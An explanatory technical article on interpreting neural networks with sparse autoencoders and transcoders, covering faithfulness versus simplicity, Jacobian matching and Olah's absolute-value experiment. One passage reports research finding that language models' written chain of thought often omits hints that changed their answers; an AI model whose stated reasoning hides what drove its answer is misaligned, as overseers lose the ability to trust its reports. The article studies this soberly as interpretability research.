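# Mechanistic faithfulness and simplicity as separate criteria for judging sparse autoencoders and transcoders

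## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and two ways they can fall short

Researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders to describe part of a neural network as a large collection of simple pieces, few of which are active on any one input. This description is called a decomposition, and it can be judged by two separate criteria. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which it arrives at its results in the way the network does, and simplicity is how short and clean it is. Chris Olah of Anthropic draws this distinction in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025).

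Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are tools of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this study is needed because engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so the finished model contains procedures that nobody wrote down.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

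A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. The numbers that a network computes on a given input are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates the list in two steps. An attention step moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to a running total, the residual stream. In its plainest form the MLP computes

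$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{in}}x + b_{\mathrm{in}}) + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the incoming list of numbers, the $W$ terms are matrices of learned weights and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry that comes out of the ReLU is the activation of one neuron. (Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of them after a nonlinear step.)

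Many neurons in such a layer are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so trying to understand the layer by noting what activates each neuron often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an image model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

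The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose a network has to fit two features, each either 0 or 1, into a single number, and stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$, except when both features are present, in which case they cancel and both appear to be absent. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, this happens on one input in ten thousand, so superposition causes few errors when features are rare. The readout method also matters, because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

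Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features whose directions are at right angles to each other still produce two polysemantic neurons if those directions sit at 45 degrees to the neurons. The case against neurons may also be weaker than researchers thought. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but that neurons are harder to interpret over the wider range of activations. It also cites *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora and colleagues, 2026), which recovered compact explanations from raw neurons in some settings. Calling neurons unreadable is therefore too strong, though they still seem to be an awkward unit for weaker activations.

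### The sparse autoencoder and the transcoder

If a layer holds more features than neurons, a useful decomposition needs more parts than the layer has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies them. It takes the activations $x$ at one place in the network and rebuilds them from a long list of learned directions, using only a few at a time:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

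Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one feature. Each feature has a row in the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which determines when it becomes active, and a column in the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is the direction the feature adds to the output. The set of features is called the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

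A transcoder has almost the same form but a different job. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Set beside the formula for the MLP, this is simply another MLP, much wider than the original and with far fewer units active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that the two tools differ only in their training objective, and one loss function covers both:

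$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{target} - \mathrm{output} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The target is $x$ for an SAE and $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ for a transcoder. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Dunefsky and colleagues call the squared term the "faithfulness loss", but it measures only how closely the outputs match.

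Researchers usually measure sparsity by L0, the average number of features active on one input. The penalty adds up the sizes of the activations instead of counting them because a count provides no useful gradient for training. Some newer designs control the count more directly. For instance, a TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero.

Why bother with transcoders, when SAEs already gave readable features? The trouble is what happens between one SAE and the next. Suppose an SAE feature before the MLP responds to Polish surnames, and a researcher finds that on one sentence it helps to switch on some feature after the MLP. Would English surnames do the same? Would Polish ones always do it? The path runs through many neurons, each with its own ReLU, and the answer may change with every input. With transcoders the direct influence of an earlier feature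 $i$ on a later feature $j$ splits into two factors:

$$f_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The first factor is how active the earlier feature is on this input. The second is the overlap between the direction $d_i$ that the earlier feature writes and the direction $e_j$ that the later feature reads. This overlap is convenient because it can be computed once from the weights and holds for every input. But, as Shi and colleagues stress, it is a property of the transcoder, and it describes the network only to the extent that the transcoder resembles the layer it replaces.

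Transcoder features seemed no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features from each kind of tool without knowing which was which, and found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. Results on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy are mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders level with SAEs or better, while the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders worse at all six layers they compared. Shi and colleagues mention uneven tuning as one possible reason.

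### Replacement models and attribution graphs

The transcoder just described is a per-layer transcoder, because its features write only to the output of their own layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the prediction for a late layer is a sum of contributions from features in many layers.

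Swapping the MLPs of a network for transcoders gives a replacement model, which researchers can run in place of the original. The match is far from perfect. For an 18-layer language model, the largest cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues had 10 million features and an L0 of 88, and the resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (They had left out the easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80 per cent confident.)

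To study a single prompt, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model had on that prompt, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output was off. This "local" replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. They use it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output. One of their prompts asks for the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already supplied. The graph shows paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the answer, "DAG".

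An SAE or a transcoder is a trained model that applies to any input, whereas an attribution graph records one computation on one prompt. The corrections guarantee the exact match, so it should offer little reassurance. Ameisen and colleagues say that it does not show that the two models use the same mechanisms.

### From describing activations to describing a computation

Olah admits that he underestimated how large a step it was to move to transcoders. An SAE models a representation. Its features are a set of axes for the activations, and if those axes are interpretable and account for the activations, they are a legitimate description of what the activations contain. They may be awkward for following the computation, but in Olah's view they will not be misleading.

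A feature with a convincing verbal description may not be one that the network uses, as Shi and colleagues observe. They cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An SAE can mislead someone who reads too much into it, but it does not provide an alternative procedure for producing the activations.

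A transcoder's encoder and decoder together are a method for computing a layer's output from its input. Using the transcoder to explain the layer amounts to claiming that the layer uses a similar method. This claim can be false even when the transcoder predicts the output well on all its training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives shortcuts and memorised inputs as examples of what a transcoder might rely on instead. Olah's worry is partly practical, because two methods that agree on familiar inputs may give different outputs on unfamiliar ones. Ameisen and colleagues likewise note that their own tool could in principle reach zero error on its training data and still have learned a different function.

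The Jacobian makes this visible. It is the matrix that says how much each output of a layer changes for a small change in each input. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2), \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At the input (3, 1) the output is (5, 2) and the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row shows how $y_1$ responds to small changes in the inputs. A small increase in $x_1$ raises $y_1$ by the same amount, and a small increase in $x_2$ raises it by twice the amount. The bottom row shows the same for $y_2$, which falls when $x_2$ rises. At the input (1, 3), the sum inside the second ReLU is negative, so $y_2$ stays at zero and the bottom row becomes (0, 0). The Jacobian of a ReLU layer therefore depends on the input.

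Now replace the layer with a single feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ and writes the direction (5, 2). At (3, 1) the feature has activation 1 and the output is (5, 2), exactly right, with one active unit where the original had two. But the Jacobian is different:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $x_2$ increases by 0.1, the original layer gives (5.2, 1.9) while the replacement gives (5.5, 2.2). At (3, 1), the replacement would have the lower loss if the penalty were a count of active units, since its error is zero and fewer units are active. This example is contrived, but Olah's note shows a transcoder learning a similar shortcut through ordinary training, in a small experiment with a network that computes absolute values.

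Transcoders cannot drift arbitrarily far from the network's computation, because each one has to match the network after a single step. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting programs to agree on the contents of memory after every operation, which would probably force them to be the same program. Modelling the computation can also recover true parts that an SAE misses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test network whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's closest matches to those vectors had an average cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two directions agree) 52.6 per cent higher than the SAE's. This test favours the transcoder, since the layer already has the sparse form that a transcoder assumes. Still, SAEs and transcoders are used to answer different questions, so the SAE is not simply the safer choice.

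### Olah's two questions

Olah proposes sorting complaints about SAEs and transcoders into two groups. The first concerns mechanistic faithfulness, or whether the transcoder captures the true mechanisms. He writes that failure here "cuts at the heart of everything we hope for in mechanistic interpretability", whereas a faithful transcoder can at least teach people true things. The second concerns simplicity, or whether the transcoder captures those mechanisms in the simplest, cleanest way. He likens a failure of simplicity to a tax, because the mechanisms can still be learned but learning them takes more work. He worries more about faithfulness, though some disagree with his reasons.

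His example of a simplicity problem is a feature that is really a curve or a surface. Some language models, for instance, appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. A dictionary with enough separate directions can approximate a circle closely. The result might be quite accurate, but it would be a list of many directions where one sentence about a circle would do.

Olah calls the note informal and very preliminary, asks readers to have low confidence in every claim, and compares it to a colleague sharing early thoughts for a few minutes at a lab meeting. He thinks faithfulness is probably a matter of degree, and he concedes that many complaints involve both faithfulness and simplicity. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe features such as "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles", which arise when narrower features take over part of a general one. Such a feature is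 clumsy, and whether it is also unfaithful depends on whether the network itself handles New York separately.

Little of this appears in the loss function. Reconstruction error compares only outputs, not the computations that produce them. The sparsity penalty reduces the number of features active on each input, which is related to simplicity, but a dictionary with a low L0 can still contain millions of features to read. A transcoder could therefore score well on both terms and still do badly on both of Olah's questions.

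Sorting programs show that the two questions are separate. Suppose the program to explain is insertion sort, which takes each item in turn and moves it left into place among the items already sorted. An explanation might instead describe selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item and swaps it into the next position. Given the list 5, 2, 4, 1, 3, both produce 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but after two steps insertion sort has 2, 4, 5, 1, 3 and selection sort has 1, 2, 4, 5, 3. On a list of 1,000 items already in order, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons and selection sort makes 499,500.

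| | Account of the insertion-sort program | Comparisons it predicts for 1,000 items already in order | Counterpart in a transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and simple | A few lines describing insertion sort | 999, which is correct | A small set of features that follow the layer's own steps |
| Faithful and cluttered | Insertion sort with every loop written out, one block of code per position | 999, after many pages of reading | A great many narrow features that together follow the layer's own steps |
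| Simple and unfaithful | A few lines describing selection sort | 499,500, which is wrong | A small set of readable features that reach the right output by another route |
| Neither | Selection sort with every loop written out, plus stored answers for some common lists | 499,500, or none if the list is a stored one; both are wrong | A great many narrow features, some of them for memorised inputs to which the layer gives no special treatment |

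All four accounts predict the sorted list correctly, so checking the output doesn't distinguish them. A patient reader could shorten the cluttered but faithful account and end up with insertion sort. Tidying the account in the third row would not make it true. Of the wrong accounts, it is also the easiest to believe because it is the most pleasant to read.

A real transcoder can belong in several rows of the table at once, because it has thousands or millions of features, and some may follow the layer's mechanism while others do not.

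### Two other meanings of "faithfulness"

In neighbouring work the same word refers to other tests, and passing one of them does not mean passing the others.

The older of these uses concerns circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour, and its faithfulness is how much of the behaviour survives when they remove, or ablate, everything else. A much-studied case is completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The measure is the logit difference: the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats faithfulness as the share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers:

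$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full network, $C$ the circuit alone and $\varnothing$ the network with everything ablated. If the full network scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated network 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that this score depends on how researchers carry out the ablation, and that a circuit can score above 100 per cent or below zero when faithfulness is measured as the percentage of logit difference recovered.

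Such a circuit consists of the network's own parts, and the test checks whether they are enough. A transcoder's features come from a separate training run, so we first have to ask whether anything in the network corresponds to them. A replacement model could recover the whole logit difference with a different algorithm from the network's, the equivalent of selection sort. Shi and colleagues place the two claims at different levels of a six-level scale. The fourth level, "functional substitution", requires the model to behave the same with the reconstruction in place. The sixth, mechanistic faithfulness, requires the account to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to.

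The other use of "faithfulness" concerns the reasoning, or chain of thought, that many language models write before answering. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) defines it as whether the stated reasoning reflects the actual computation. The standard test puts a misleading hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as information going from prompt to answer without passing through the written reasoning. According to studies summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), this happens often enough to matter, though reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model can't get the answer without it.

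Chain-of-thought faithfulness raises a problem similar to Olah's, since a plausible chain of thought can be as misleading as a readable but unfaithful transcoder. But the model under study writes the chain of thought itself, and researchers can show that the text is unfaithful by giving the model a hint that influences its answer but goes unmentioned. A transcoder is a second computation trained separately from the model, so testing its faithfulness requires comparing it with the model's own computation.

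## What it takes for two computations to be the same mechanism

To judge whether a transcoder uses the same mechanism as the layer it replaces, we first have to decide what must match. Some possible standards are much stricter than others. One is that the transcoder reproduces every output in its training data, and a transcoder can meet this standard while failing all the others.

### From matching outputs to matching interventions

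The weakest standard is agreement on the training data. Reconstruction error measures this, and selection sort would pass as an account of insertion sort.

Agreement is harder to achieve on other data, especially data of a different kind. If a transcoder trained on news articles relies on memorised phrases, a test on poetry or computer code may reveal it. Such tests can prove that two computations differ with one clear disagreement, but can't prove that they are the same, because some inputs always remain untested.

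In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues take another approach, defining mechanistic faithfulness as how closely a replacement matches the original layer's response to small changes in the input. For very small changes, this means comparing Jacobians. The comparison is demanding because, for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each example gives 1,000 output values to check but a million Jacobian entries.

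The Jacobian also carries information about the layer's parts. For a layer of ReLU neurons it is

$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} w^{\text{out}}_i \,\big(w^{\text{in}}_i\big)^{\top}$$

Here $w^{\text{in}}_i$ is the vector of neuron $i$'s input weights, and $w^{\text{out}}_i$ is the vector of its output weights. The Jacobian is the sum of the outer products of these two vectors over the neurons active on $x$. If $x$ changes so that one more neuron becomes active, the Jacobian changes by exactly that neuron's outer product, so comparing Jacobians over many inputs is close to comparing weights.

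Olah describes the Jacobian as a natural standard form of the weights, which can differ for trivial reasons. Srinivas and Fleuret point out in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) that reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change what it computes. Doubling a neuron's input weights and offset while halving its output weights doesn't change it either. The Jacobian stays the same in both cases.

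Two layers can have matching Jacobians but different parts. For example, a layer can compute the absolute value $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, while a layer with a direct linear path from input to output can compute it as $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$. Both have a slope of 1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$, so comparing their outputs or Jacobians cannot distinguish them. Removing a part from each layer can reveal the difference. At $x = 3$, the first layer gives 0 without its $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ neuron, and the second gives −3 without its $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ term.

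A stricter standard therefore requires interventions to have the same effect in the layer and the transcoder. Large changes to the input are easy to compare because a researcher can make the same change to both. Removing a part is harder to compare because a researcher has to decide which change to the network corresponds to removing a given transcoder feature, and training the transcoder doesn't provide a rule for this. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare Jacobians in language models and list the lack of intervention tests as a limitation of their work.

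### Bushnaq's standard

Stefan Heimersheim reports a definition that he credits to his colleague Lucius Bushnaq. Under this definition, a decomposition is mechanistically faithful if interventions on it, such as ablations, have corresponding interventions on the weights of the original network.

Suppose a decomposition describes a network as three mechanisms, A, B and C, which the network's actual weights, $\theta_{ABC}$, all implement. There must then be another setting of the weights, $\theta_{AB}$, that removes C and leaves A and B working as before. There must also be settings $\theta_{AC}$, $\theta_{BC}$, $\theta_A$, $\theta_B$ and $\theta_C$ for the other ablations. If no setting removes C alone, C is not a separate mechanism of that network, even if the decomposition lists it as one.

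The definition is about weights because any transcoder would pass the same test on activations. Suppose a researcher removes one feature from a transcoder, computes the transcoder's new output and pastes it into the network in place of the MLP's output. The network's behavior will exactly match what is predicted from the altered transcoder, even if the transcoder's mechanism is entirely wrong, because the MLP plays no part in producing the pasted output. This may be a good way to find out what later layers do with the altered output, but it provides no evidence that the MLP contains the feature.

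Heimersheim also gives an example of a decomposition that fails. A layer multiplies its two-dimensional input by five, using the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the network has packed 100 million features into those two dimensions. It is tempting to describe the layer as 100 million components, one for each feature, but no change to the matrix removes just one of them.

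For example, suppose three features have directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ that are 120 degrees apart, so that they add up to zero. Any matrix that still multiplies $v_2$ and $v_3$ by five must turn $v_1 = -v_2 - v_3$ into $-5v_2 - 5v_3$, which is $5v_1$. So changing the response to $v_1$ requires changing the response to at least one of the other two. Heimersheim concludes that the layer has a single component.

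A still stricter assumption, weight linearity, is that the weights of the separate mechanisms add up to the weights of the whole network, so that $\theta_{ABC} = \theta_A + \theta_B + \theta_C$. It underlies methods that split a network's weights into parts, including the one Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Heimersheim is unsure whether trained networks satisfy weight linearity, and he suspects that transcoders cannot meet even Bushnaq's less strict requirement.

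Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives a practical reason for linking a decomposition to the network's weights. When a decomposition has a different form from the network, it is hard to know which edits to the parameters would change the network's algorithm precisely and predictably.

### Olah's absolute-value experiment

To show that transcoders can fail on mechanism while doing well on output, Olah needed a layer whose mechanism he already knew. He chose one that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

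$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The training inputs were sparse. Each coordinate took a random value between −1 and 1 with a fixed probability, which Olah calls the density, and was otherwise zero. The transcoder's loss combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Olah applied tanh to the activations in the penalty, so the penalty levels off as an activation grows and comes closer to counting active features. With the ordinary penalty, his transcoders used their spare capacity to learn duplicate features.

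The transcoder learned the correct mechanism on these data. Its features were almost exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$, each writing to its own output coordinate, with a small remainder.

Olah then made one particular point appear again and again in the training data:

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots)$$

When $p$ made up 5 per cent of the inputs, the transcoder learned a new feature, which contributes

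$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(a\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $a$ is a scale and $b$ a threshold. The product $p \cdot x$ adds up the first three coordinates, so with a high enough threshold the feature is active only when all three are large together. It then writes $p$ itself. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The ordinary features for the three coordinates had changed as well, and no longer became active on $p$.

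A datapoint feature can be faithful. Language models very likely memorise some of their training data, and a transcoder should then have features for the memorised items. But the absolute-value layer gives $p$ no special treatment, so the transcoder had memorised something that the original layer had not.

A transcoder forms datapoint features of this kind only if the point $p$ recurs in its training data and the training rewards sparsity, since memorising $p$ lets one feature replace three. Olah varied both the point's frequency and the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed. A transcoder can therefore memorise a fairly rare input if the sparsity penalty is strong enough.

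Olah's measure of memorisation, which he calls crude, is how far a feature's output on $p$ extends in the direction of $p$, minus the output's largest entry among the first three coordinates, with negative results set to zero. A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) on $p$ scores $\sqrt{3} - 1$, about 0.73. An ordinary feature that writes (1, 0, 0) scores zero, because it extends only 0.58 in the direction of $p$ and its largest entry is 1. Olah also compared each feature's contributions over a large sample of inputs with those of the ideal features, and found the datapoint feature there too.

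The setting is very small and Olah introduced the repetition deliberately, so we can't infer from the experiment how common such features are in language models. It does show that ordinary training can produce them even when the correct solution is available and the transcoder is known to be able to find it.

### A shortcut worked by hand

A smaller example shows why such a solution is attractive in training. It is an illustration, and the formula below is not the one that Olah's transcoder learned. Take three inputs that are never negative. The absolute value then changes nothing, and the true layer is simply $y_i = x_i$, with one active feature for each input above zero. Compare it with this shortcut:

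$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(x_i - \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\Big) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

It has four features. Three of them each respond to one input, but only when that input is larger than the other two combined. The fourth responds when the total exceeds 2, and it writes to all three outputs.

| Input | True output | Shortcut's output | Active features in the true layer | Active features in the shortcut |
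|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), the repeated point | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.1, 0) | (0.5, 0.1, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |

The shortcut is exact on $p$ and whenever only one input is active. It is wrong when the third coordinate of $p$ drops to 0.5, because all three outputs drop too. Setting the first coordinate of $p$ to zero makes the whole output zero. The last row is unrelated to $p$, and the shortcut loses the second input entirely and gets the first one wrong.

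Ordinary training might barely penalise these errors. Suppose $p$ makes up 5 per cent of the training data. In the rest, each input is zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The true layer has 0.18 active features per example on average, and the shortcut has 0.08. Outside the repeats of $p$, two or more inputs are active together only about three times in ten thousand, so the shortcut's squared error is about 0.06 per cent of the total squared size of the outputs, for a reconstruction score of about 99.94 per cent.

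If the sparsity penalty adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ to the loss for each active feature, the shortcut has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.001. If $p$ made up only 0.5 per cent of the data, $\lambda$ would have to be about ten times as large. The shortcut reduces the penalty on $p$ by an amount proportional to both $\lambda$ and the number of repeats, while the loss from its errors hardly depends on either. This is probably why the product of repetition and sparsity pressure matters in Olah's experiment.

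Bushnaq's standard does not clearly rule out the shortcut. Without its fourth feature, the shortcut computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \sum_{j \neq i} x_j)$. The original layer could compute the same function with different input weights, but this would mean changing the weights of every neuron, which is hardly an ablation. To rule out the shortcut, the standard needs a limit on which weight changes count, and Heimersheim's brief statement does not specify one.

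### Putting a number on the mismatch

Jacobian alignment measures how similar two Jacobians are. It treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\mathrm{alignment}(A, B) = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}$$

Lindsey and colleagues compute this for the original layer and its replacement on each input, and average the results. A score of 1 means the Jacobians are identical apart from their overall scale. Two unrelated Jacobians score close to 0 if the layer is large.

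At $p$ the true layer and the shortcut have the Jacobians

$$J_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{shortcut}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each output of the true layer depends only on its own input, while each output of the shortcut depends equally on all three inputs. Olah saw the shortcut's pattern in his trained transcoder. The formula's numerator is 3 and its denominator is $\sqrt{3} \times 3$, so the alignment is about 0.58.

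No transcoder with a single active feature could score higher at $p$. The Jacobian of one feature is the outer product of the direction it writes and the direction it reads, and a matrix of that form has an alignment of at most 0.58 with the true Jacobian. Lindsey and colleagues note more generally that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian, the number of independent directions in which it can respond, cannot exceed the number of active features. A very sparse transcoder may therefore be unable to match a layer that responds in many independent directions, whatever its features are.

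The score is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the layer. In the earlier example with two inputs and two outputs, the one-feature replacement had an alignment of 0.74 despite having the wrong mechanism. Two random 3×3 matrices often have an alignment of 0.3 or more, positive or negative, while random 1000×1000 matrices typically have values around 0.001. A score of 0.3 would therefore be almost no evidence of shared structure in the small case and clear evidence in the large one, though even there it would leave most of the Jacobian unexplained.

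### Training for a matching Jacobian

Since the Jacobian exposes the shortcut, Olah tried adding the mismatch to the training loss. The extra penalty is

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

which takes the difference between the two matrices and adds up its squared entries. For the shortcut at $p$, the difference has zeros on the diagonal and six entries of size 1 elsewhere, so the penalty is 6. In the example with 5 per cent repetition, a weight of $\lambda/3$ on this penalty would be enough to cancel everything that the shortcut saves on sparsity, even without counting the mismatches on other inputs.

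Calculating full Jacobians for a large layer at every training step would be extremely expensive. Olah avoids it by testing one random direction at a time. Let $D$ be the difference between the two Jacobians and $v$ a random direction of length 1 in a space of $K$ dimensions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, K \lVert D v \rVert_2^2 = \lVert D \rVert_F^2$$

The vector $Dv$ is the difference between how the layer's output and the transcoder's output change after a small step in direction $v$. The two sides are equal because $v$ is equally likely to point in any direction, so the square of each entry of $v$ averages $1/K$ and the product of two different entries averages zero. The cross terms in $\lVert Dv \rVert^2$ therefore vanish on average, leaving the sum of the squared entries of $D$, divided by $K$. Multiplying by $K$ gives the full penalty.

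A single estimate can be inaccurate. For the shortcut at $p$, with directions scaled to length 1, (1, 1, 1) gives an estimate of 12, while (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) each give 3. These three directions are at right angles to one another, and their estimates average 6, the correct value. Over many training examples, the errors largely cancel.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida had used almost the same calculation in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) to keep the Jacobians of image classifiers small. With batches of 100 images, one random vector per image worked about as well as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on a small network for handwritten digits, and at most about twice as long in their other tests.

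Matching derivatives is also an older idea than transcoders. In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) trained networks to match the slopes of a target function as well as its values. This greatly reduced the error on new inputs for six of seven standard test functions. The seventh was very bumpy, so slopes at a few points were a poor guide to its values between them, but the method did better there too once it had enough data.

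In Olah's experiment, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three coordinates of $p$ remained slightly rotated from their correct directions. Olah presents this result as a sign that the problem can be worked on, and does not claim that Jacobian matching is the ideal solution.

### How much a matching Jacobian guarantees

Srinivas and Fleuret showed that Jacobian matching is closely related to the simpler idea of comparing outputs on more data. Let $e(x)$ be the difference between the two outputs, and add a little random noise $\xi$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, to the input. On average,

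$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e(x + \xi) \rVert^2 \approx \lVert e(x) \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}(x) - J_{\text{Transcoder}}(x) \rVert_F^2$$

For ReLU layers, the approximation is very good as long as the noise rarely switches a neuron on or off. The shortcut has no error at $p$, but when noise of 0.1 is added to $p$, its average squared error is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. Penalising the Jacobian mismatch therefore has nearly the same effect as training the transcoder on slightly altered copies of every example. The comparison then includes many more inputs than the original data, but only ones close to it.

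Czarnecki and colleagues proved that for any finite set of points, and any choice of values and slopes at those points, some ReLU network matches them all exactly. A transcoder could therefore, in principle, match every output and every Jacobian in its training data and still behave differently from the original model between those points. However, the proof doesn't limit the size of the network, while a transcoder has a fixed width and a penalty on active features, so experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

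Random directions may also be inefficient. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021), which is about training one image classifier to imitate several others, argues that real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most random directions lead out of that part, so noise in those directions is uninformative. The paper proposes deriving the directions from the Jacobian of the network being imitated. Its claim that this needs fewer examples is a conjecture. For transcoders, directions that lead away from real data may still be useful, because one reason to care about mechanism is to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

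Training can also get round the penalty by using features with large weights and a very negative offset. Olah compares this to gradient masking, a problem in research on adversarial attacks, where a network learns to manipulate its gradients. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1 - 9.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x_1 = 1$, but its slope there is 10. A transcoder could use features like this to correct its Jacobian at the training points while leaving the shortcut in place. At $x_1 = 1$, this feature would add only 0.01 to a penalty that sums activation sizes, but a full 1 to a count of active features. Olah found that the tanh penalty helped significantly, because it is closer to a count. He also suggests penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, so that a large slope would add to the penalty.

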